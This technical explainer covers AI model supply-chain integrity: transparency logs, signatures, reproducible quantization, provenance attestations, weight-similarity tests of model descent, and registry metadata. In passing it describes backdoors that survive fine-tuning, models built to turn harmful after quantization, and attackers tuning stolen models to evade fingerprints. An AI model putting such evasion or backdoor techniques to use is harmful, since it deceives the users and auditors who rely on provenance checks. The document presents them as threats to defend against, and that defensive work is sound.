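Rekor is a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but shouldn't be able to alter. It follows the example of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. That system was a response to the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. A log lets a website's owner discover a false certificate, though it can't prevent someone from obtaining one.

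Users need to confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading all of it. Rekor makes this possible with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash. Suppose the log has eight entries and DentalAI's is number 3. Rekor hashes each entry, which gives h₁ to h₈. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root.

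To prove that entry 3 is included, Rekor provides three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ (which covers entries 1 and 2) and h₅₆₇₈ (which covers entries 5 to 8). The user's computer calculates h₃ from DentalAI's entry, then works up the tree. Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end.

- h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the root that Rekor has published and signed, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't there, an attacker would have to find different inputs that produce the same hash, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

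Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion), the proof contains 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes, small enough for DentalAI to include in model.sig.

The proof doesn't rule out a dishonest log operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows DentalAI the one without a forged entry. Independent witnesses can detect this by comparing the roots that different people receive. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) cites such witnesses and monitors as the reason he doesn't regard Sigstore's central log as a major problem.

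The log helps DentalAI only if the company watches for new entries under its own identity. If it finds an entry it didn't authorize, someone has probably stolen an account or an employee is acting without permission, and DentalAI can warn its users.

The log also makes it risky to send one customer a special version. To give the clinic altered weights, a hub would need a valid signature from DentalAI's identity, and that signature would be recorded publicly. Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that users can be sure of seeing the same version as everyone else. In practice, this also depends on someone noticing that two different sets of files are presented as the same version.

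### What signing costs

Meiklejohn and colleagues measured how long it takes to sign well-known open models on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

| Model | Size of all files | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.88 seconds | 1.36 seconds |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.73 seconds | 2.23 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167.36 seconds | 168.26 seconds |
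| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,940.62 seconds | 1,941.23 seconds |

Hashing takes nearly all the time for large models, and the signature adds less than a second. Llama-3.1-70B is five to six times the size of gemma-7b but took almost 100 times as long, because its files did not fit in memory and the computer had to read them from disk. Hashing a 1-terabyte test file took 800 seconds, compared with 4,151 seconds to save it.

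Checking the signature takes about 6 milliseconds, but the user also has to hash the files, which takes about 32 minutes on this machine for the largest Llama model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that such delays make it impractical to check a model at every stage of its lifecycle. It proposes hashing on graphics processors and re-checking only the parts that have changed.

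Half an hour matters little to a publisher that releases a model this size a few times a year, but it matters more to a company that wants to check the model whenever a server starts. The company could verify the signature when the model arrives and use faster checks after that.

### Who signs, and who checks

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs in the OMS format, and the catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. Nvidia illustrates the badge with its catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. That signature is evidence that Nvidia released the files, but to know whether they match Meta's original, a user has to trust Nvidia or compare the files.

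To check a model, users install the signing tool, download the model and its signature, fetch Nvidia's certificate and run a command. The instructions tell them to get the certificate from NGC's own web address, so someone who took over NGC might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together. Users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

The AI company Cohere signs all its Command language models on Hugging Face, as it announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (October 2025). IBM also signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Users who downloaded a signed model during the July breach could have confirmed that it was the publisher's version without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Most publishers on the hub probably didn't sign their models.

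Kaggle's position is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google and its partners "integrated" the format into Kaggle, but then describes an experiment and a prototype, so it isn't evidence that ordinary Kaggle models have signatures. In the design it describes, publishers upload models as usual, and the hub signs them automatically using each uploader's hub identity.

Automatic signing would get around the reluctance that Schorlemmer and colleagues found, but it would also make the hub responsible for confirming identities. An intruder who controlled that part of the hub could sign in any publisher's name, although the log would record the signature. Users would still have to check which account had signed a model, because a fake account can have its uploads signed too. The case study's claim that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a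 fake account is therefore too optimistic.

Most download tools don't seem to check signatures by default. IBM and Nvidia both tell users to run a separate command to check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, finds that some publishers sign their models but that checking during download "remains manual". A signature that nobody checks doesn't protect users, though it could still help investigators after an incident.

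### Knowing whose signature to expect

An impostor can also sign a model. Open-OSS could have signed its fake Privacy Filter with an address it controlled, and the signature check would have succeeded for anyone who entered that address as the expected identity.

The user gives the signing tool both the expected identity and the identity provider. For Granite, the identity is Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the provider is IBM's own login service. The provider matters because a careless or dishonest one might confirm an IBM address for someone who doesn't work there.

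Josefsson complains that newer signing tools have given up on distributing public keys, whereas PGP, the older standard that GPG follows, at least tries to solve the problem. Sigstore makes it easier, since people can recognise an email address at ibm.com more readily than a long random key. But they still have to know which address IBM uses for signing. If they copy it from the model card, an impostor can put a false one there.

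A company can look up the identity once, on the publisher's own website, and put it in the settings of its download software. Every later release then has to match it. Someone still has to handle changes, because publishers sometimes switch to a new address and strangers can take over names. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name could publish to more than 1,500 packages. GitHub has since released fixes.

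### Stolen identities and broken cryptography

If an attacker takes over release@dentalai.example or modifies a build job, Sigstore will still issue a certificate for that address or job, and the resulting signature will be valid. Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen token is useful, and the log gives DentalAI a chance to notice the misuse, but neither protects a clinic that installs the model before DentalAI warns its users.

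*No, not RSA-2048*, which the security company Chainguard published on 3 December 2026, explains that Sigstore accepted a defective kind of public key. This flaw, combined with the way Sigstore handled timestamps, let an attacker with one stolen identity token keep forging valid signatures indefinitely, even though the certificate expired after 10 minutes. Chainguard reported the problem on 22 November, and Sigstore's developers released fixes the same day. People who verify signatures with older software should update it.

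The mathematics behind a signature method sometimes turns out to be weak. In *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed*, Zorz (2026) reported on 7 December that AI models had found flaws in widely used cryptography, though not in the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. If a publisher's signature method proves insecure, the publisher has to sign its releases again with a safer one, and users have to stop accepting the old signatures because an attacker might be able to forge them.

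### Old releases with valid signatures

A signature normally stays valid after the publisher has replaced the model. Suppose DentalAI has published a corrected version of toothfAIry. An intruder at the hub could remove the new version and offer the old one as the latest. The old version's files, manifest and signature would all match, because DentalAI signed them.

The clinic would be protected if it had pinned the second version's commit or digest. But someone who asks for the newest version needs a trustworthy way to find out which one that is. DentalAI could put a version number in the signed manifest. Users could then detect an old model with a new label, but they still wouldn't know that a newer one existed. OMS has room for such extra information, although in 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed support for it as a future feature.

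The Update Framework (TUF), a system for secure software updates, deals with this by having publishers regularly sign a short statement of the current version. Each statement soon expires. If the hub hides a new release, it eventually has no valid statement to show, and the user's software can raise an alarm. Publishers have to keep signing even when nothing has changed, which takes more work than signing each release once.

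### Converted models

Many people run models that someone else has compressed to fit on a laptop. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, so the original signature no longer matches.

The person who converts the model can sign the new file, but this signature only shows who made the conversion, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. A dishonest converter could add a backdoor and still sign the result. To show that the converted file comes from DentalAI's weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

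Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weight files. None of the other 198 recorded everything Liu and Tsai's method requires to repeat the conversion. For 148, the original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available, but there was no complete record of the software and settings. By comparison, independent rebuilds can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

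Despite the result of zero out of 198, someone could still repeat these conversions by finding the right settings through trial and error. The GGUF format has no field for much of the missing information.

The settings matter because two honest people can convert the same model and get different files. The converter divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest rounding error. This involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some programs round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The difference is tiny, but it can change which scale the converter chooses.

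Turning off the combined calculation made the results identical on the two kinds of computer that Liu and Tsai tested. In the one model they measured, the error in predicting text rose by only 0.06%, which could have been chance.

They propose that converters sign a list of everything they used, including the digest of the original weights, the settings and the calibration data. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare the result. To test this, they tried to reproduce eight files from four popular repositories. With only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. After they added the exact settings for each part of the model and the right rounding method, seven of the eight matched on an x86 processor. They never found the right settings for the last one, which came from an older version of the software.

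The calibration data, a file of statistics that the converter uses to identify which weights matter most, caused a further difficulty. When Liu and Tsai recalculated the file from the same text, the numbers came out slightly different, and using them changed 141 of the converted model's 335 tensors. People who convert models therefore have to publish the exact file they used.

Seven out of eight is encouraging, but all four repositories came from the same publisher, who documents conversions unusually well. Repeating a conversion also can't reveal a problem in the original weights. Researchers have shown that an attacker can design a model to behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. An honest converter would turn such a model into a harmful file, and everyone who repeated the conversion would get the same file.

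## Records of how a model was made and what it descends from

DentalAI's signature on toothfAIry shows that DentalAI released the files, but not which model it started from or which X-rays it used for training. Users can find that out from what the publisher declares, from a record the training system signed, or from the weights, which usually resemble those of the model they came from.

### What publishers declare

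Most of what people know about a model's origin comes from its model card. On Hugging Face, publishers can add a `base_model` tag that names the model they started from. In *modelDNA*, a paper on their tool for detecting model descent, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out that the tag is optional and that the hub doesn't verify it. They cite a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the hub's models document no parent.

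Some of these models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. But that is expensive, so most of the 60% presumably have a parent that was not recorded. Horwitz and colleagues had to fill in missing parents by hand for the largest model families, and Hugging Face once organised volunteers to propose corrections.

No comparable figure seems to exist for incorrect tags. The known cases of false claims came to light because someone with the right skills happened to look. In June 2024, people discovered that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, comparisons of weights undermined the claims made for Reflection-70B, which its makers had marketed as a breakthrough.

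Even a correct tag names only the parent model's repository, not a commit. If the parent has changed since, a reader can't tell which version the publisher used.

These gaps matter more for open models than for those a company runs on its own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harmful one. Nobody can recall the copies either, so if DentalAI's base model turned out to be dangerous, its publisher could warn only the people it knew about.

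### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For a model, it can include the base model, datasets, training software and their licences. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have fields for models and data.

Unlike a model card, a bill of materials is written in a format that programs can read. If a dataset turned out to contain stolen records, a hospital with 200 models could search all its bills of materials for that dataset. With model cards, somebody would have to read 200 pages of free text.

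The content is still the publisher's account. Sharif (2026) notes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that both formats document a model's lineage without verifying it cryptographically. A publisher can sign the finished list, but the signature only proves who wrote it. If a program generates the list from the model card, the list will repeat the card's gaps and mistakes.

### What passes from a model to its derivatives

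In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used `base_model` tags to trace the parents and derivatives of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. Only 3,765 of these models (22.2%) had a tag naming a parent. Among the listed models, 136 had served as the base for 419 others, which together had 22,963 downloads. Of those 419 derivatives, 43 (about 10%) were also in the database.

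The true share of unsafe derivatives may well be higher. The study's main example, a sentiment classifier called lxyuan/distilbert-student, had 24 tagged derivatives, most of which had not been scanned. The study also couldn't include derivatives whose publishers had left out the tag.

But Protect AI counts any ability to run code as unsafe, so a derivative may inherit only the file format. Only four of the 24 had switched to Safetensors. Malicious code in the parent's pickle file wouldn't normally end up in the derivative, because the training program writes new files. A backdoor in the weights may remain, however, because further training starts from those weights.

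Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in code from 817 GitHub repositories that used the listed models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's provenance.

### An attestation for one training job

An attestation is a signed statement about a model, such as a record of the process and inputs that produced it. Ideally, the system that ran the process creates the attestation automatically, so nobody has to remember what they used.

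Suppose DentalAI made toothfAIry by fine-tuning an open image model called vision-base. DentalAI's training service could describe the job with SLSA provenance, placed inside an in-toto statement. The in-toto statement identifies the file, and the SLSA fields describe how the job produced it. A simplified version might contain the following:

| Field | Value for toothfAIry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
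| `_type` | in-toto Statement, version 1 | Format of the outer layer |
| `subject` | model.safetensors, SHA-256 9ae7…3f | The file that came out of the job |
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Format of the remaining fields |
| `buildType` | DentalAI fine-tuning job | The kind of job, which determines how to read its settings |
| `externalParameters` | Three passes over the data | Settings chosen by whoever started the job |
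| `resolvedDependencies` | vision-base weights, SHA-256 71be…c4 | The exact base model |
| | X-ray collection, SHA-256 e02a…58 | The exact training data |
| | Training code, Git commit 8d15…6b | The exact program |
| `builder` | DentalAI's training service | The system that ran the job and vouches for the record |
| `metadata` | Run 412, 2 to 4 May 2026 | Which run it was, and when |

The clinic checks the digest and the signature as it would for a signed model, except that the signer should be the training service. The clinic then knows which version of vision-base to look up, which the `base_model` tag didn't specify. If vision-base also has an attestation, the clinic can use it to identify the model that vision-base was built from. If someone later finds a backdoor in vision-base, a search for 71be…c4 will find every model whose attestation lists it.

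The reliability of these records depends on the training service. If a DentalAI engineer can access the service's signing key, they can sign a false record. SLSA therefore has several levels of assurance, and the third requires the service to prevent the jobs it runs from accessing its signing key.

An honest service can also produce an incomplete record. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing all dependencies, so the record might omit extra images that a job downloaded while running. A digest also doesn't describe the data it identifies, so the collection e02a…58 could be full of wrong diagnoses, or of X-rays from patients who never agreed to their use.

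With ordinary software, someone who doubts a build can run it again and compare the results. This is rarely practical for training, which is expensive and may give slightly different numbers each time. Conversion jobs are much easier to repeat, as Liu and Tsai showed, so their attestations are easier to check.

### Committing to training data

DentalAI may not want to publish its X-rays, and privacy law might forbid it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers commit to their data with a Merkle tree, the structure Rekor uses for its log. DentalAI would build the tree from its X-rays and publish only the root. It could later prove to a patient that a particular X-ray was in the collection, using the same kind of proof that Rekor provides for a log entry.

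Proving that an X-ray was *not* in the collection takes more work. If the entries are in sorted order, DentalAI can show the two between which the missing one would have to be. But this reveals something about the neighbours. The proposal therefore makes two changes:

- A verifiable random function determines each entry's position. Its output looks random to outsiders, but DentalAI can prove that it calculated a position correctly.
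- The tree stores H(D, r) in place of a plain hash, where D is the X-ray and r a secret random number. Without r, a stranger who guesses the right X-ray can't confirm the guess.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the method using existing software. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a single proof took tens of microseconds. The method would suit someone who adapts a large model with a few hundred images, because they could show that they had added no copyrighted pictures and leave questions about the original model to its publisher.

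An absence proof can rule out only exact copies of an image, because changing one pixel changes the hash. More seriously, DentalAI could commit to one collection and train toothfAIry on another. Every proof would still succeed, without showing which images toothfAIry was trained on.

Someone therefore has to connect the commitment to the training run. The trainer can give a trusted party, such as a regulator, the data and a detailed transcript of the run. Alternatively, the trainer can use hardware that protects a program from the computer's owner and can sign a report of what it ran. The most ambitious option is a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince anyone that the training happened as claimed without revealing the data.

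Researchers have built such proofs for simple statistical models and for some neural networks, but the proofs are either very large or very slow to produce. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no system that had been shown to work for large models at reasonable cost. The reason is the sheer amount of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of one. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, that gives

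6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 × 10²² operations.

The proof has to account for all of them, and proving an operation costs far more than performing it.

### A draft standard for the whole chain

Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from a model's training data to its individual answers. The first record covers the data, and later ones cover the weights, quantization (optional) and deployment, followed by a signature on every answer. Each contains the hash of the one before, so an auditor could trace a single answer back to the record of the training data.

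The document is an individual Internet-Draft, submitted on 31 March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft. The document's author intends it to become an IETF standard, but it isn't one, and its expiry date of 2 October 2026 has passed.

The example record for training data includes statements that all the data is licensed and that screening found no poisoned documents. A signature adds little to these unverified claims, because readers still have only the publisher's word for them.

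The quantization record is more useful because it contains the digests of the original and compressed weights, the digest of the conversion program, and the rounding error in each layer, so unusually large errors can raise suspicion. But it has no field for calibration data, which Liu and Tsai needed to repeat some conversions. The error check would probably miss models designed to turn harmful under ordinary rounding, since their errors would look normal.

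### Testing whether two models are related

A model's weights may show which model it descends from, even if the publisher declares nothing and there is no signed record. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. Two models trained from separate random starting weights end up with very different weights, even if they learn from the same data.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that models A and B started from independent random weights. The test statistic measures how similar the models are, for instance how close their weights are on average. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as much similarity as observed if the null hypothesis is true.

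The researchers calculate it using a symmetry of neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number. Their order is arbitrary, so shuffling the units and rearranging their connections to match doesn't change the model's output.

1. Measure the similarity between A and B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again. Repeat this T times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as similar to B as the original A. Call this number k.
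4. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (T + 1).

If the models are independent, A's original order has no connection to B, so it is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. If B descends from A, each unit in B is still a slightly changed copy of the unit in the same position in A, and shuffling destroys this match. With 99 shuffles, a related pair will usually have k = 0 and p = 0.01.

More shuffles would give smaller p-values but take longer. A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether the matched units are in the same order. It tests each layer separately and combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms.

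Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, and the tests found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For related pairs, the faster version gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, the smallest value the computer could represent normally. Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, gave p-values of 0.60 in one version and 0.25 in another. The researchers also trained two models on identical data from different random starts. The exact tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, so none would have wrongly identified the two models as related at the usual threshold of 0.05.

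The false-alarm rate equals the p-value threshold the user chooses. Someone who compares one model with 1,000 unrelated candidates at a threshold of 0.01 should expect about ten false matches. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ avoids this and misses almost no real relatives, because their p-values are far lower.

A low p-value doesn't show which model came first. Model A could descend from model B, B from A, or both from a third model. Release dates often settle the order, but not when a company has trained on weights that leaked before their release.

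The exact test also assumes that nobody has tried to hide the connection. After fine-tuning, a thief could easily shuffle the hidden units without changing any of the model's answers. The researchers therefore developed a second test, which matches A's units to B's using one set of weights, matches them again using another set that has to be shuffled in the same way, and checks whether the two results agree. This test doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but its output behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs and was still near zero for every related pair. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make Llama 3.2 3B.

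### How much change a comparison can survive

Other methods, called fingerprint comparisons, give a similarity score instead of a p-value. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six of them on the same models. The table shows the scores that three of these methods gave when comparing Llama 2 7B with models that descend from it. PCS compares the weights directly. ICS compares combinations of weights that shuffling doesn't change. TrFP, the researchers' own method, runs both models on the same 200 texts and measures how much each layer changes the signal passing through it.

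| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | PCS | ICS | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, trained on another 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2, another 13 billion tokens | 0.928 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| CodeLlama, another 500 billion tokens | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.999 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B, cut down and retrained | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.885 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the weights. Only training on hundreds of billions of tokens, or removing large parts of the network, makes a direct comparison of weights less clear. Even then, a PCS score of 0.533 is strong evidence of common descent, because unrelated models averaged 0.034. This is why Zhu and colleagues could easily trace CodeLlama's descent.

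With a cut-off of 0.5, TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. Three methods that compare the models' internal signals identified every related pair but wrongly labelled most unrelated pairs as related. REEF rejected none of the unrelated pairs, CREF rejected 2.1% and AttnDiff rejected 28.6%. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who developed AttnDiff, report that related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22.

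These results are hard to reconcile, and each team found that its own method worked well. Tang and colleagues give a good reason for the false matches. The usual formula for comparing internal signals is biased when there are few texts and many dimensions. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. A correction lowered that score to 0.001, but unrelated language models still averaged 0.69 after it, probably because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways.

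A quantized model can usually still be matched to its original. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B with the original and got a similarity score of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding errors at 4 bits are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning, so it can be hard to tell which of the two altered the model. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare mathematical properties of the weight matrices and also report stable scores after quantization and pruning.

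### Searching for an unknown parent

The methods described so far require the user to already suspect which model is related to the one being tested. modelDNA instead compares a model with a database of 37 well-known base models. It reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, sampling the same positions each time, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer.

In a test on real models, the tool identified the right parent in 13 of 13 cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the 107 comparisons were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, and at that rate a scan of the whole hub would lead to false accusations against many publishers. Bin Adil and Aamir treat false accusations as the worst kind of error, so the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. It reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B,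 whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

They also print the scores of unrelated models next to each result. The need for this became clear in July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued about the number for days, but it is much easier to interpret knowing that unrelated models score between about 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party was able to repeat it.

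Merged models are a special case, because they have several parents. People make them by averaging the weights of existing models, so the merged weights y are approximately

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1,

where x₁ to xₙ are the parents' weights and the α's are their shares. modelDNA finds the shares that fit best. The creator of Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still declined to certify the model as a merge, since two of the parents were nearly identical.

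The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and the result can be misleading if one is left out. When the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B was missing, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

### Distillation and models behind an interface

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, comparing weights will not connect it to the teacher. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent. A company could therefore use distillation to copy much of a rival's work without being detected by any test described so far.

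The detectable ancestor of many "distilled" models is the base model they started from, not the teacher whose outputs they were trained on. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its larger R1 model. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the words that models were about to produce in response to 250 factual prompts. The true base model ranked first among the candidates for one of five R1 distillations and second for the other four.

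Their scores also show why similar behaviour is weak evidence of descent. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. After a correction for vocabulary, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33.

When a company offers a model only over the internet, outsiders can examine only its behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether two models are related, which sends both the same prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. It then checks whether they agree significantly more often than unrelated models of the same type. For a French model that writes Python code, good comparisons would be other French models and other models that write Python. The result depends heavily on this choice, since a poor comparison group makes any two French models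 look related.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a more rigorous test based on the order in which a model was trained on its texts. Another developer's model is very unlikely to show traces of the same order by chance, so the test gives exact p-values. But it requires either a lot of output from the suspected model or training several extra models, and outsiders can't check the result until the developer discloses at least part of the order.

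### Evasion and watermarks

A thief can try to remove the resemblance with further training. Tang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew exactly how TrFP worked and adjusted a stolen model to lower its score. The score fell sharply on the attacker's own test texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's, which the attacker hadn't seen. Stronger attacks mostly damaged the model. The defence works only while the owner keeps those texts secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test that supports the accusation. Bin Adil and Aamir also cite attacks that have defeated fingerprints previously thought to be robust.

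Publishers can instead add a mark deliberately. A text watermark makes certain words slightly more likely, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. The program that picks each word usually adds the watermark, so anyone who runs an open model can avoid it by using a different program. Publishers can also train the watermark into the weights, but Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that further fine-tuning removes it. This is probably because the new training data does not reinforce the pattern, so the weights can drift away from it.

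Another method is to train the model to respond to a secret phrase in a way that no other model would. The publisher can then test a suspect model by sending it the phrase, without access to its weights. But the publisher has to plant the response before release, so this method can't trace models that are already public.

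## How internal registries record origin, and how they lose it

Comparing weights can show that a company's model probably descends from a certain public one, but a company with good records wouldn't need to do this. The internal registry is the obvious place to record a model's origin, because whoever registers the model usually still knows where it came from but may have left the company a year later.

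MLflow, a popular open-source program, includes a model registry, as do the cloud services Amazon SageMaker, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. All four identify a model version by a name and a number and record where its files are stored. They require very little information about its origin.

### What a version entry contains

MLflow numbers the models that a team registers under the same name in order, starting with version 1. According to MLflow's *REST API* reference, whoever creates a version must supply only the model's name and its source (the address of its files). They can also add a description, the training run's ID and tags.

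MLflow's *Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersion* lists the 18 fields of the finished entry, including the creator, the creation time and the current aliases, which are names such as "production" that point to a version. No field holds a digest of the files.

SageMaker, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, requires even less. According to AWS's *CreateModelPackage*, adding a new version to the registry requires only the name of the model's group, and the address of the files is optional. AWS's *ModelPackage* lists what the stored entry can contain.

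| Information | MLflow | Amazon SageMaker |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Required, editable | Required |
| Version number | Automatic | Automatic |
| Address of the files | Required | Optional, editable |
| Origin | Optional ID of the training run | Optional source address, repository, commit and base model |
| Creator | One field | One field, plus another for whoever last changed the entry |
| Approval | Often a tag, editable | A status, editable |
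| Digest of the model's files | No field | Optional ETag |
| Free text | Description and tags, editable | Description, plus up to 50 custom properties, which are editable |

Most of these fields hold whatever text a person or script supplies. The commit in a SageMaker entry, for example, could belong to the company's own training code or to the public model the company started from, and someone reading the entry later would have to guess which.

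MLflow's API call for updating a model version can change only the description, not the source address. Users can still overwrite tags, move aliases, rename the model or delete the version. If a team records the upstream commit as a tag, anyone with permission to edit tags can replace it with a different commit.

SageMaker allows more changes. *sagemaker_update_model_package*, a reference page for using SageMaker from R, lists the approval status, custom properties and inference specification among the fields an update can change. The inference specification includes the address of the model's files, so someone could point version 7 to different files without creating version 8. The approval status is a separate, optional argument, so the version might still be marked as approved afterwards.

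CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for managing cloud resources from a written template, is stricter. According to AWS's documentation, changing the inference specification through CloudFormation creates a replacement entry. Changing the group of fields that contains the repository and commit does the same, and the ordinary update call has no argument for those fields. They are therefore a safer place than the custom properties to record an upstream commit, as long as the team notes somewhere which repository the commit belongs to.

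SageMaker's nearest equivalent to a digest of the model is the ETag in AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition*. Amazon's storage service gives each file an ETag, which normally changes when the contents do. But if someone uploads a large file in parts, the ETag also depends on how they divided it, so two identical copies can have different ETags. An engineer also can't compare such an ETag with the SHA-256 digest that a hub shows for the same file. SageMaker has a ContentDigest field, but it is for reports on things like a model's accuracy and bias.

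Vertex AI entries also combine a storage address with labels that people choose. Google Cloud's *如何使用模型版本别名*, a Chinese guide that now calls the registry Agent Platform Model Registry, includes a sample program for uploading a new version. The program supplies the address of the files, a description, the aliases and a container image (a package of the software that will run the model), but no digest or upstream commit. Google may offer fields that the sample doesn't use. Azure Machine Learning entries have similar core fields: a name, a version, an address and an optional link to the training job.

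Databricks, which created MLflow, sells a managed version whose catalogue accepts only models with a "model signature", according to MLflow. This describes the model's inputs and outputs, for example that it takes a question and returns text. Despite the name, it isn't a cryptographic signature and doesn't identify anyone. Databricks' *Model Alias* shows that an entry can also record the workspace where the training run took place, which could help a large company find the team responsible.

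### A public model becomes version 7

Suppose an imaginary company called Northlake builds a customer-support assistant from Larkspur/helper-8b, an equally imaginary public model.

1. On 5 September 2025, an engineer downloads the model by name. The hub returns the newest commit, 52e1…9c, which includes the publisher's signature file, model.sig.
2. The engineer converts the weights from pickle to Safetensors.
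3. A training job, run 88, fine-tunes the model on 40,000 past conversations with customers.
4. A script uploads the result to Northlake's cloud storage and registers it in MLflow on 20 September as support-assistant, version 7. The script uses an account that the whole team shares. The engineer writes "helper-8b, tuned on support chats" in the description.
5. The team points the alias "production" to version 7.

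In September 2026, Larkspur announces that an intruder with a stolen upload token had replaced the weights of helper-8b for three days in September 2025, and lists the affected commits. Northlake needs to find out whether its assistant was built on the altered weights.

| What Northlake wants to know | With the default entry | With the upstream commit, digests and signatures |
|---|---|---|
| When did the team register version 7? | 20 September 2025 | 20 September 2025 |
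| Who uploaded it? | The shared account | The person or build job that signed it |
| Which model did it start from? | Some model called helper-8b | Larkspur/helper-8b, commit 52e1…9c |
| Is that one of the affected commits? | Unknown | Yes or no, from Larkspur's list |
| Had Larkspur signed the downloaded files? | Unknown | Yes or no, from the signature and the digests |
| Are the stored files still the ones the team registered? | Unknown | Yes or no, from the digests |
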